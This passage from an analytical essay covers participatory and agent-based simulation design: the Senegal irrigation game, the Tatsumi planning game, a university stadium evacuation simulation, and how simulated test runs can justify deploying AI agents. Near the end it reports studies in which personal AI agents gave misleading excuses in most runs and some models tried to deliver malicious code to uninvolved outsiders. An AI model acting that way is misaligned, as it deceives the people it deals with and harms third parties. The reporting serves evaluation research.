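To create the program, a language model extracts the study's materials and procedure from the paper and marks anything missing or contradictory. The researcher compares this description with the original text and has to approve it before the tool writes any code. In a trial, 12 social scientists each reconstructed a study they knew. All 12 completed the process, reviewing 98 marked problems in total. They saw the tool as useful for understanding published studies and preparing new ones, but stressed that its results couldn't replace evidence from people. Liu, Shang and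 colleagues take the same position.

Trial runs with simulated people should be good at revealing mistakes that would affect any participant, such as a missing instruction or a round that never ends. They are less likely to reveal instructions that confuse people but not language models, or a session so long that people stop paying attention. Researchers would still need a few human volunteers to find those problems.

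Simulated answers would also be a poor guide to how many people to recruit. In a simple comparison of two groups of independent players, the number of people needed is proportional to the square of the spread between individuals. On the grid with fixed neighbours, that spread was 17.0 points among people and 6.9 among agents, and (17.0/6.9)² is about 6. A researcher who relied on the agents' spread would therefore recruit only about a sixth of the people needed.

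## How stakeholders take part in designing a simulation

The airline customer in HAS-Bench wanted an economy seat because a researcher had written that into her instructions. If real customers care more about something else, such as keeping a family on one flight, running more simulated conversations will not reveal it. Real customers could point out the mistake before anyone runs the simulation. People who take part in this way are co-designers, though many of them also play roles in the simulation.

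Much of the experience with co-design comes from research on shared water, land and forests, where the approach is known as companion modelling. *Our Companion Modelling Approach* (Barreteau and others, 2003), a charter for the approach, describes a cycle in which researchers keep comparing the model with the field and leave their assumptions open to discussion. A well-documented early case is a game about irrigated rice in Senegal. Projects like this mostly report what participants said and what changed as a result, and rarely have a comparison group.

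### Why farmers played the model

Groups of farmers in the Senegal River valley grow rice on land irrigated by a shared pump. By the late 1990s, many of these irrigation systems were doing badly, although none was more than about 30 years old. In *Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems*, Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty (2001) describe SHADOC, an agent-based model for studying whether poor coordination among farmers was part of the reason.

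In the SHADOC simulation, a pumping station feeds a canal with five watercourses, and each watercourse supplies a row of plots. An open plot gets twice as much water as the next open plot downstream. If three plots are open, the last farmer gets 1/7 of the water. If the first farmer then closes their plot, the last farmer gets 1/3. Farmers also depend on one another for credit and for running the pump. After each season, a dissatisfied farmer copies the rules of another who did well.

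Few of the real farmers had the time or training to check SHADOC's code. Barreteau and colleagues therefore turned the model into a role-playing game, so that farmers could act out its assumptions and object to them. They also wanted farmers to accept the model as a fair basis for later discussions, and they cite cases in which models failed in negotiations because their builders hadn't shown all stakeholders how the models were made. The game couldn't replace the computer model, because game sessions are slow and differ in too many ways to be compared easily.

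A full version of the game would have needed about 60 players, each making similar choices more than a hundred times. In the simplified game, 10 to 15 players have one plot each. They draw cards that set their social status, how intensively they farm and whom they repay. On each turn, another card determines whether they can go to their plot that day. The plots are drawn on a board out of sight of the "village", because real plots can be several kilometres from home. Players also choose people to manage the water, the pump and the credit. The researchers wrote a second, smaller program with the same rules as the game.

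### Choosing the people and the question

Stakeholders often know better than modellers who else a plan affects, such as labourers who work on other people's plots, but they rarely help choose a project's participants. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 papers about AI projects that involved stakeholders. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects, often based on assumptions about people's backgrounds. Only six projects built relationships with a community that then helped choose participants.

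Even a well-chosen group may be unable to speak freely together. Barreteau and colleagues warn against mixing superiors and subordinates in one session, and note that people with an interest in the outcome may play strategically. They suggest that neutral players can play the game while stakeholders watch and comment. Organisers could also hold separate sessions for landowners and labourers and compare their objections.

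Stakeholders also know which problem is most urgent, whereas modellers tend to arrive with a question that suits their methods. In Senegal, the researchers chose to study coordination, and a dispute in the village of Wuro-Madiu suggests that this was a good choice. *A role-playing game in irrigated system negotiation* (Daré and Barreteau, 2003) reports that the farmers' group there had failed to repay 6 million CFA francs and the bank would no longer lend it all the money it needed. Some farmers wanted to share the available credit among everyone, but those who had repaid their loans in full wanted enough to cultivate their whole plots. A simulation that covered only water would have left out this conflict.

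Organisers usually decide what question to study before they involve stakeholders. Only eight of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined involved stakeholders in shaping the system's scope and purpose. In interviews, researchers blamed short deadlines, uncertain funding and targets set by management. A team that has to choose its question early can still ask participants what the question leaves out, and publish their answers with the results.

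### Roles, resources and rules

A modeller can find formal roles in an organisation's documents, but stakeholders know whose support a decision needs in practice. In Wuro-Madiu, some farmers called in a facilitator to settle a dispute over credit. He first won over influential men, including the village head and the imam. These men authorised a small group to work out a proposal, and a majority of the farmers then voted for it. The game has managers for water, the pump and credit, but no village head or imam, so it would be a poor way to predict how Wuro-Madiu would settle such a dispute.

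The same applies to resources. A modeller might list water, land and credit but overlook the time farmers need to travel to their plots. The Senegal game represents this travel time with separate areas and cards that keep some players at home. But each added resource makes a game longer and harder to learn, so designers have to ask which ones change people's decisions.

Stakeholders know which rules people follow and which exist only on paper. A federation of village associations played the Senegal game first and considered several rules unimportant, so the researchers removed them. A rule that seems minor to each farmer may still affect the whole system, so the researchers could check such a change by running the software with and without those rules.

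A game's length can also make its rules less realistic. Barreteau and colleagues chose about eight turns per season, because players need to water their rice at least twice but get bored if they repeat the same action too often. A player who misses one turn loses an eighth of the season, far more than a farmer loses by missing a day, so the game may exaggerate the harm done by a short absence.

### Playing and debriefing

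The researchers held five half-day sessions, one with the federation and four with farmers from the irrigated systems they had studied. Players were satisfied with how the game represented their situation. They took it seriously enough that some made sure the researchers wiped the board before leaving, so that people from other villages couldn't see how they had behaved. But no session got beyond the second season, so the players could judge the roles and rules but not whether the model correctly simulated how a system changes over many years.

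In October 1999, the researchers held a three-day workshop with ten players from different parts of the valley, including farmers, heads of irrigation associations and agricultural advisers. This group played more seasons and largely agreed that the simulated system's development matched their experience. However, most chose to be intensive farmers who repaid their debts, which real farmers don't always do. The workshop therefore tested only some of the model's scenarios, and probably the easier ones, since a group that repays its loans is less likely to run out of credit.

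Players can reveal habits that they wouldn't think to mention in an interview, but they also bring their real relationships into the game. Daré and Barreteau studied this by recording sessions, questioning players afterwards and comparing the game with real negotiations over loans. They found that players accepted the game as a simplified picture of their situation, but that their social background affected how they played their roles. If a player lends money to an uncle because they are related, researchers learn how families in the village help each other but little about the game's lending rule. Researchers should therefore ask players in a debriefing why they made their most important moves.

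It also lets players compare experiences. Barreteau and colleagues think this made the game so good at starting discussions, because problems that each farmer had known about separately became common knowledge.

The most important disagreement at the 1999 workshop was about caste. SHADOC gave farmers a rank in a strict social hierarchy, which affected who could lend money to whom and who could work for whom. The players flatly refused to accept that caste mattered in irrigation. Two local observers thought the players might have been saying what they felt able to say in front of strangers, shortly before a presidential election and in a country where castes officially no longer existed. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that caste has no effect. Private interviews might have produced different answers, though people may not want to discuss caste with researchers even in private.

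### Revising the model and using the results

The players did agree that other social hierarchies affected who exchanged money and labour. Barreteau and colleagues therefore decided to represent hierarchy in general terms and let the person running the game choose an example that suits the group. This change is sensible because the simulation depends on who can lend to whom, not on what the ranks are called. It doesn't settle whether caste also affects these exchanges.

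Stakeholders can best judge whether a revision addresses their objection, but to do so they have to take part again after the revision. In Delgado and colleagues' sample, 68 projects used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-playing to find out people's preferences or values. Of these, 57 involved people only once.

The last step is to decide what the results may be used for, which organisers should discuss with stakeholders before anyone plays. Stakeholders know which results could harm them, as the farmers who wanted a clean board evidently did. A project's purpose can also change. In another project in the same valley, stakeholders helped design a game and a model from the start. D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues (2003) describe how the aims of such work develop from agreeing on a shared picture, to exploring collective choices, to testing regulations and ways of enforcing them.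 A farmer who agreed to help describe an irrigation system hasn't agreed to help enforce rules against their neighbours, so organisers should ask for consent again when the purpose changes.

Participatory simulation should not be used to replace democratic decisions. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that participation organised by companies or other private bodies can't do this, especially for laws that the state enforces by coercion. A planning game may inform a council's vote, but the people who happened to play it have no authority to decide for everyone else.

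The players in Senegal named the game and the model *njoobaari ilnoowo*, roughly "the irrigator's overnight bag", and several asked to keep the game for discussions in their own villages. This suggests they found it useful, but by 2001 nobody had used it to support such a discussion. The players changed rules and roles, but the researchers chose the question, wrote the first version and decided which objections to act on.

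### Three workshops on AI agents

Tools like VirT-Lab let people who can't program set up a simulation, but research in this area has focused more on scientists than on stakeholders. *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 97 works on how people interact with agent-based simulations, and it defines the human users as researchers.

Researchers at the University of Southampton asked members of the public what AI agents should be like. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops from 2024 and 2025. The first two had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. They completed stories in which an agent had done something extraordinary or awful, built models of imaginary agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh, and described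 how these agents might help or harm a community.

The 14 participants produced 14 designs. At the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations discussed the designs in five groups. They placed each design on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 according to when it might be possible, and considered whether it would work, how to improve it and what resources it would need.

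The members of the public could invent agents quite freely, but they had little influence over what happened to their ideas. Each workshop had new participants, so the inventors weren't there when the experts judged their designs. Schneiders and colleagues say the inventors might have benefited from that discussion. The experts would probably have benefited too, because an inventor could have explained which features were essential and which were just the easiest to build out of Lego. The project hasn't yet turned any of the designs into a working system, and Schneiders and colleagues describe doing so as an open problem.

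A simulation could be a useful step between a Lego model and a finished product. If someone writes a story about an agent that cancels an elderly neighbour's care visit, a designer can turn the story into a scenario with roles, permissions and private information, and test whether current agents make that mistake. The writer could then check whether the scenario still includes what worried them.

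### A planning game with trained agents

*A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (Gao, 2025) presents a digital board game in which AI agents play the stakeholders. The largest version represents Tatsumi, a low-lying Tokyo district often exposed to typhoons, on a 12-by-12 grid. Four agents take turns building houses, shops, parks, flood barriers and other projects. Each project uses up money and reputation and affects the surrounding cells.

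Gao trained the agents by reinforcement learning. In outline, each agent's reward is

R = α × own resources + β × urban development + γ × resilience

where the development score averages greenery, vitality and density, and the resilience score averages adaptability, sustainability and flood resistance. The weights α, β and γ are what make one stakeholder different from another. The last two columns of the table show how they affect a choice between two projects. In this invented example, a shop adds 10 to the builder's resources and 5 to development, while a flood barrier costs the builder 5 and adds 20 to resilience.

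| Agent | α | β | γ | Reward for the shop | Reward for the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Balanced | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Interest-driven | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Environment-focused | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 11.0 |

Only the environment-focused agent prefers the barrier. But if the balanced agent's weights were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, it would score the shop 4.7 and the barrier 5.9, so it would prefer the barrier too. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences what gets built.

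In 10,000 runs, the trained agents averaged a total score of 452.1, compared with 357.3 for agents that acted at random. One typical game scored 427, while the district's actual 2025 map scores 288 by the same method. The agents were trained to raise these scores, whereas the people who built the real district had other goals and constraints, so the higher score doesn't show that the agents' plan is better for Tatsumi. The agents' plans had more greenery and flood resistance than those from random play, but less vitality and density. The scores don't measure whether residents would accept that trade-off.

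People can join a simulation in Gao's framework by taking over an agent and choosing its moves. This lets them influence one run, but they currently have no say in the simulation's design, including the weights, the available projects and the scoring. Gao presents these as part of the framework and doesn't report that any Tatsumi stakeholders helped to choose them. Gao also lists the lack of a full-scale study with human participants as a limitation.

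Gao hopes to capture different people's views in the reward functions, and residents could easily take on more of the design by setting the weights themselves. But the weights only determine how much each goal already in the formula counts. Representing a tenant who worries mainly about rent would require adding a term for rent to the formula and rules to the game for how building projects affect rents.

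Such changes are harder to make with trained agents than with cards and a blackboard. In Senegal, the organisers could drop a rule and start the next session. Gao trained the Tatsumi agents for 100 million episodes with each of three random seeds. If participants change an important rule, the agents have to be retrained, or they will keep playing strategies that suited the old game. A workshop could begin with agents that follow simple rules or written instructions, and train agents only after participants have settled on the design.

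### Objections to participation

Critics of participation in AI worry that organisations ask for people's views without giving them any power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They note that workshops that cities require before approving a building project can become a performance in which experts ignore what people recommend. Delgado and colleagues found that only eight of 80 projects let stakeholders contribute to decisions about the AI model itself, such as its type or its objectives, and none let them rule out using AI. The last figure is partly a result of how they chose the sample, because they looked for papers on designing AI systems and would probably have missed a project that stakeholders had persuaded to do without AI.

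Whether consultation is enough depends on its purpose. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists several reasons to involve people, including learning from their expertise and giving more power to those who have little. Consultation can achieve the first, as the farmers showed when they improved a model they didn't control, but not the second, and organisers shouldn't claim otherwise. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of involvement, which was still better than nothing. They reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces a more meaningful process. Organisers can answer much of this criticism by announcing beforehand which decisions are open and explaining afterwards why they rejected a proposal.

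Another objection is that the people who take part don't represent those who are affected. Birhane and colleagues point out that an invitation never reaches everyone and typically misses the worst-off, people who can't read well and people with no time to spare. This matters most when organisers want to say what a population prefers, because they then need something close to a random sample, which some deliberative assemblies use. It matters less when they want to correct a model. If a farmer points out that the pump doesn't run at night, the correction is useful even if the farmer is unusual. But a group without labourers may never notice that a model treats labour as free, so organisers still need people from every role in the simulation.

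Some projects use stand-ins for stakeholders, for instance by asking teachers to speak for children or training a model on people's stated preferences. Delgado and colleagues describe a project on allocating resources in which many people's priorities changed while they were answering questions. Someone might first think only of resources near their own home, then start to consider poverty elsewhere. A model trained on the early answers would be out of date by the end of the session. Simulated participants based on old interviews have the same weakness.

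Organisers also influence the answers by how they frame the question. The research team, from a computer science department, opened the first two Southampton workshops with an introduction to AI. Schneiders and colleagues admit that they weren't objective and recommend being aware of one's own bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, because organisers still don't know how much their introduction influenced participants. They could find out by giving two groups different introductions and comparing the resulting designs.

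Stakeholders take part more fully when their community sets the agenda. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They refused to share the data with companies, insisting that Māori people should build any technology based on it and benefit directly from it. Many groups of stakeholders lack the skills and organisation to run such a project. Community control also works best when one community has the strongest claim to the subject. A flood plan, for example, affects people with competing claims, so giving control to one group could exclude the others.

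Taking part is work, and organisers often pay little or nothing for it. Sloane and colleagues say that people should be able to consent or refuse, and that those who contribute should be offered compensation. Payment can affect a game, however. Experiments in economics often pay players according to their winnings, and Barreteau and colleagues object that this assumes everyone wants to maximise their gains. A fixed fee for each session avoids this problem because players earn the same whatever they do. But a fee doesn't settle who benefits from the result. The Senegal game, for example, has also been useful for teaching students in France, South Africa, Thailand and the Philippines. An agreement with the players could cover such uses and give them a copy of the game, which several of them wanted.

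### Measuring influence on the design

Attendance shows how widely organisers consulted, but not whether participants changed anything. Delgado and colleagues propose a scale with four levels: organisers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussions of fixed options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process and its outcome. A project can be at different levels for its purpose, scope, choice of participants and methods, so each needs its own rating. In the Southampton workshops, for example, organisers collaborated with the public on imaginary agents but gave them no role in judging feasibility.

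Birhane and colleagues offer 17 questions that help with these ratings. They ask, for example, whether participants can question the product's existence, withdraw without harm, and change decisions made in earlier phases or the evaluation plans. If the answer to all of these is no, a project can still collect useful opinions, but it gives participants little control.

These ratings describe what participants were allowed to do. Organisers can find out what participants actually changed by keeping a log of each design decision, as in this reconstruction for the Senegal game.

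| Decision | Before stakeholders played | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Researchers chose coordination among farmers | No change reported |
| Rules | Researchers simplified SHADOC | Researchers removed a few rules the federation thought unimportant |
| Social status | The model included caste | Researchers chose a more general hierarchy |
| Use | Research and explaining the model | Players asked for the game for their villages, but hadn't yet used it there by 2001 |

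Ten corrections to the wording of cards matter less than one change to the question, so a simple count of the changes would be misleading. A simulation also lets organisers measure how much the changes affect the results. They can run the original and revised designs many times with the same random seeds, then compare which plan comes out best. In the Tatsumi game, they would train one set of agents with Gao's weights and another with residents' weights. If the second set built homes where the first built flood barriers, the residents' influence would be substantial. If both built much the same district, either the residents agreed with Gao or the weights made little difference, and organisers should check whether the residents had any say over the parts of the design that did affect the results.

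Even if stakeholders greatly influence the design, taking part may not improve what they do afterwards. Bonté and colleagues piloted a laboratory experiment to test whether people who model a shared resource together then manage it more cooperatively. The pilot shows that researchers can test this under controlled conditions. A full study would need many groups, including some that manage the same resource without having modelled it first.

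## A case from start to finish: planning a stadium evacuation

A project by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got closer to practical use than the Senegal game, because it led a university to change how it prepares for emergencies at its graduation ceremony. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes how the researchers and the university's emergency team developed five versions of a simulation between May 2024 and August 2025. The LLM agents stand for people in a crowd, so the project tests a plan for human coordination, and its results don't show how AI systems in real use should coordinate with one another.

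The team plans evacuations, sends public warnings and works with the police and other groups on campus. Its five core members gave interviews or reviewed versions of the simulation. For a yearly event, they usually improved the previous year's plan through discussion. After each major event, they wrote an after-action report on what had worked and what had failed. They knew about crowd simulations with coded rules but had never used one, because they doubted it would capture the details that mattered in their work. They did not promise to act on the researchers' results.

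### How the simulated crowd works

In the final version, a language model (GPT-4.1) decides where each agent wants to go and writes its messages, while coded rules move its body. Most agents belong to a group, such as a student with one to eight relatives or friends. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Software tells each undecided agent where it is, who is nearby, how far away the exits are and what any nearby coordinator recommends. Agents in groups also see their group's messages.
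2. The language model can choose one of 12 destinations for the agent: four exits and eight other places, such as the family seating. It also writes a message to the group.
3. Code moves the agents towards their destinations, steers them around obstacles and slows them down in crowds.
4. An agent that reaches an exit leaves the simulation. At any other destination, it waits for the group members who chose the same place, and then they discuss what to do next.

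A typical agent covers 24 pixels per round in a stadium 2,400 pixels long. If it has between 4 and 30 others close by, its speed is

speed = 24 × [1 − (n − 4)/26]

where n is the number of others, but the speed never falls below 6.4. With 17 others nearby, the agent moves at half speed. Agents with accessibility needs start from 16 pixels per round.

Code also controls the 50 coordinators, who represent volunteers directing the crowd. When an agent comes within 50 pixels of a coordinator who recommends a different exit, its whole group has a 50% chance each round of stopping to discuss the recommendation. An agent that walks straight past a coordinator is within range for about three rounds, so the chance that its group stops is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The language model then decides whether to follow the advice.

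### The version nobody could check

The team's first concern was communication, so the first version simulated how students might misread official announcements and spread rumours online. It had 100 agents, each with its own personality. In one run, an anxious student saw a notice restricting dormitory access as a violation of rights and posted an outraged message.

The three team members who reviewed this version doubted that it was realistic and saw no way to check. Much of the real communication in an emergency happens in private channels, and some of it is among people overseas whom the team cannot reach. One member warned that acting on such results in a high-risk situation could be dangerous and suggested starting with something less risky.

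Checking mattered because, under the simulation's settings, a rumour was bound to spread quickly if a few agents repeated it, whatever the announcement said. Each post reached a random 70% of the agents, so two posts would together reach about 91%. Without data on real posts, nobody could tell whether 70% was realistic.

The researchers and the team looked for an equally important problem that they could observe. They chose the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, the largest event on campus. It takes place every year, so they could at least watch how the crowd leaves when there is no emergency.

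### From an empty rectangle to a stadium

The second version put 500 student agents in a rectangle with an exit at each corner. The agents heard an evacuation announcement, exchanged messages with friends and chose a corner. Three team members saw this version in early April 2025, and only one of them had reviewed the first. They said it lacked aisles and bottlenecks, the congestion that real bodies cause, people with disabilities, the volunteer coordinators and the wording of the real announcement. They also pointed out that about 10,000 people might attend.

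By the end of April, the researchers had a version with 3,000 agents and most of these features. Wheelchair users sat in their designated area and could use only certain exits, and eight coordinators directed the students near them. The same three reviewers were much more confident in this version. One noticed that the real volunteers stood at the bottom of the stadium, so people reached them only after choosing a direction and beginning to collide. He suggested moving the volunteers closer to the seats. Another wanted to show recordings of the simulation to volunteers, whose training had relied on slides.

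The team did this before the ceremony in May. The simulation contained only students and coordinators, but more than half of those attending the ceremony were relatives and friends of the graduates. When the event ended, many students went to look for their families, which caused the worst congestion, around the family seating. The volunteers had trained with recordings of the simulation, which may still have helped them learn their positions but were a poor guide to where the crowd would be densest.

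The fourth version had nearly 13,000 agents. Roughly 3,000 were students, and almost all the others were relatives and friends. In June, the three reviewers compared it with their memories and with recordings of the ceremony. They found that the simulated crowd gathered in familiar places and that its departure resembled the 20 minutes they had watched in May. One of them said this gave the team "baseline trust" in the simulation.

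### Comparing evacuation plans

In the fifth version, the researchers used the simulated stadium to compare plans for severe weather and for a bomb threat. They varied where the coordinators stood and whether the announcement named specific locations. They also tried opening an extra exit.

An exit at the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23.0%. A team member then proposed a different exit, behind the stage, where a temporary gate could replace part of a fence. It was less effective than the northwest exit in the simulation, so the team dropped the idea.

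The direction of the main result is easy to believe, but its size is less certain because Li and colleagues don't report the number of repeated runs or a range of error. Simple arithmetic produces a similar figure. If all exits are equally busy and nothing else limits the flow, going from three exits to four reduces the evacuation time by 25%, and going from four to five reduces it by 20%. The agents' conversations may therefore have contributed little to this result. A run in which every agent walks to the nearest exit would show how much the conversations added. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with traditional crowd models to future work.

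The measure also excludes the last 20% of the crowd, about 2,600 people. The simulation includes 44 students with accessibility needs, about 0.3% of all agents. If they were all in that last 20%, a plan could make their evacuation much slower without changing the 80% figure. Reporting separate times for these students and for the last person to leave would reveal such a problem.

Moving the coordinators changed little, although the suggestion had seemed convincing when the team watched the third version. This result depends heavily on the coded rules. A coordinator can influence only agents within 50 pixels, and the areas within reach of the 50 coordinators cover at most 14% of the stadium. A volunteer with a megaphone would reach much further. Before concluding that positions hardly matter, the researchers could repeat the comparison with a larger radius and different chances that a group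 reconsiders.

The project led to three proposals. The team adopted two and sent the third, the northwest exit, for a feasibility review. Li and colleagues report that the project influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning. In its August 2025 after-action report, the team committed to using the simulation again. Other ideas failed because the team could not act on them alone. For example, a bomb threat raises questions about police authority.

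### Five explanations for why the team used it

Li and colleagues propose five mechanisms to explain how the simulation became useful.

| Mechanism | What it claims | Example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Validation filter | People use a simulation only for situations in which they can check it against something they know | The team rejected the rumour simulation and welcomed one of the ceremony |
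| Trust bootstrap | Trust earned in an ordinary situation extends to unfamiliar ones | After the June review, the team began to explore emergencies and new exits |
| "Fix-it" response | A flawed simulation prompts experts to mention things they had not thought to say | When all agents moved equally fast, a team member asked about people who need a ramp |
| Details of the setting | The agents' surroundings matter as much as the agents | A realistic weather announcement made a team member think of bomb threats |
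| Co-evolution | The team's needs and the simulation's abilities develop together | Seeing the third version gave the team the idea of using it for training |

The last mechanism depends on a distinction between policy and procedure that one team member drew for the researchers. A simulation will not change the university's policy, which is to protect life and property, but it can change the procedures for carrying out that policy. The team was most likely to adopt changes to procedures it controlled itself.

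The researchers drew all five mechanisms from a single project, with no similar project for comparison, so the mechanisms are hypotheses about what made the difference. The project also provides evidence against the simplest versions of two of them. One is the validation filter, the idea that a team has to check a simulation before finding it useful, but this team used the third version for training before comparing it with a real ceremony. It seems to have been enough that the simulation looked right and that someone could check it later.

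The fix-it response improved the simulation but missed the largest gap. In the objections that Li and colleagues report from the second and third reviews, no one mentions that the simulation lacked families, which the researchers added after attending the ceremony. Experts may not notice when something very familiar is missing. Li and colleagues also argue that the flawed versions drew out knowledge that direct questions had not. To test this, researchers could ask one emergency team to list everything a stadium simulation needs, show another team a flawed simulation, and compare the first team's list with the second team's objections.

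### Does trust carry over to an emergency?

The trust bootstrap matters most because the simulation is meant to prepare for events that the team hopes never to see. It describes what happened here, since the reviewers accepted the ordinary departure and then began to ask about emergencies. No emergency occurred that could show whether they were right to extend their trust.

Even for an ordinary day, the evidence is limited. The reviewers judged the match largely by eye, from remembered events, recordings and pictures of the crowd. They had helped to design the simulation, so they were partly checking their own work. The researchers built the fourth version after watching the May ceremony, then compared it with that ceremony. One reviewer was impressed that agents stayed in the family areas, as people had done, but the researchers had listed those areas as possible destinations.

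Next year's ceremony would be a better test. The researchers could finalize the simulation in advance, record how many people they expect to leave through each exit and how long 80% of the crowd will take, and then compare these predictions with what happens. The ceremony they observed appears to have been Carnegie Mellon's own, where the president conferred 6,741 degrees (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025), more than twice the number of student agents. The university's *Main Commencement Ceremony* page set no limit on guests, so the size of the crowd and the share of families could change considerably from year to year, and the researchers would need predictions for several possible crowds.

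An ordinary departure also tests only part of what an emergency simulation needs.

| Part of the simulation | What the May ceremony could test |
|---|---|
| Stadium layout | Routes that people used that day |
| Walking and congestion | Behaviour in a crowd that is not in a hurry |
| Families looking for one another | Behaviour when nobody is in danger |
| Coordinators | Whether people follow directions when little is at stake |
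| Evacuation announcement | Nothing, because nobody had to evacuate |
| Choices under threat | Nothing |

It is reasonable to trust the parts of the simulation that stay the same in an evacuation, such as the width of an aisle. There is much less reason to trust the language model's decisions, because fear and urgency may change the behavior that seemed to be confirmed on an ordinary day.

The emergency team later found such a case while using an interactive version with 12,278 agents, described in *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026). Users can add threats, exits or police officers during a run, question individual agents, and return to an earlier moment to try another plan. Five members of the university's team used it to plan for a tornado and for an active shooter. In the shooter scenario, agents gathered in orderly formations when they should have scattered. A team member questioned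 the agents and concluded that they were trying to reach agreement within their groups before moving.

Agents' own explanations can be unreliable, but this one matches the program, which makes groups discuss where to go. That rule is the likely cause of the simulation's failure in an emergency, but it probably also helped the simulation pass its test on an ordinary day, when families meet and decide together how to leave. Parts of the simulation may still be useful for emergencies, but a good match on an ordinary day can't establish that people will behave as simulated when they are in danger.

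The team could recognise this error because it had a clear idea of how people behave during a shooting. Other surprises were harder to judge. When agents ignored an announcement and kept walking towards an exit near a fire, one member was frustrated at first, then decided that the simulation had shown him something he hadn't considered. He may have been right, since people don't always follow announcements, but the agents could also have been wrong. To tell which, the team would need evidence from outside the simulation, such as videos of real evacuations. Another member noticed that the agents gave very similar answers when questioned. Other simulated participants have shown the same lack of variety.

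One finding required much less trust in the agents, because anyone can confirm it with a map. In some evacuations, only one accessible exit was available, so people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium, even with a shooter present. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises, and Li and colleagues write that the finding led to real changes in infrastructure. However, the simulation's map lacked underground tunnels that planners take into account and entrances that people could use as exits. The team would have to add these before relying on the simulation to compare routes.

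The interactive version lists its settings and the source for each one. Some come from published research, such as how crowding slows people down. Others are assumptions, including the probability of a stampede and how much a nearby police officer disrupts a shooter. The 50% chance that people react to a coordinator is also an assumption, though it draws on reviews of how people behave in evacuations. A team can use the list to see which settings to vary before trusting a comparison between two plans.

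Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one institution, could not observe behaviour under threat and did not test whether the new procedures make people safer. They suggest measuring whether training with the simulation changes what coordinators do in drills. A drill would also be a first check of the simulated coordinators, because observers could count how many people change direction when a volunteer tells them to. But a drill would lack the fear of a real emergency, and its participants may be more obedient than a real crowd.

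## What a simulation result can justify

The university's emergency team could compare its simulated crowd with an ordinary ceremony but not with an emergency. A similar gap exists between any test of AI agents and their later use. Suppose a hospital wants agents to arrange shift swaps for its nurses. Each simulated run covers one ward for one night, and in 300 runs the agents never leave the ward short of staff. The managers have to decide whether this result justifies letting the agents handle real shifts.

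### From simulated runs to a decision

The 300 runs are evidence about a simulated ward. A decision about the hospital also rests on four assumptions:

- The clean record is more than luck.
- The simulation contains whatever would cause failures on a real ward.
- The agents will behave in the hospital as they did in the test.
- The remaining risk is acceptable, compared with how nurses swap shifts now.

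Running the simulation more times only reduces the chance that the result was due to luck. No simulation can determine how much risk to patients is acceptable, so the managers have to decide that. The rest of the argument can be wrong at several points.

The simulation may test the wrong task. If it covers only routine shift swaps, it provides little evidence about a week when a third of the nurses have flu. It may also misrepresent people, for example by having simulated nurses answer every message immediately. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises researchers for treating fluent, consistent text as a sign that simulated people behave like real ones.

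Missing incentives are harder to notice because a simulation runs smoothly without them. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which personal agents divide up work for their employees. Alice privately refuses to work with Bob because he harassed her in the past. In one version, another colleague asks her to keep 4 pm free, which is the only time Bob can meet. When the researchers removed her reason for avoiding Bob, Alice's agent usually asked to move the other appointment and took the task with him. When she had that reason, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed and used it as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. This behavior would not have appeared in a simulation where nobody had anything to hide.

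The hospital may also end up using a different agent from the one it tested. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively creates a new agent. Changing the instructions can have a large effect. In the simulated company, 71% of the agents running on open models revealed the private preference when they had no instruction about confidentiality, but only 1% did when they had a strong one.

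A new version of the model can change even more. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which gave models a cybersecurity task in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to uninvolved outsiders. The rate was 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model, the results of the 300 runs apply to an agent the hospital no longer uses.

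### How many runs are enough

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

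Whether a 1% failure rate is low depends on how often the hospital will use the agents. Twenty wards have 7,300 ward-nights a year, and at that rate a ward would be short of staff on 73 of them. Twenty runs without a failure would be compatible with about 1,000 understaffed ward-nights a year.

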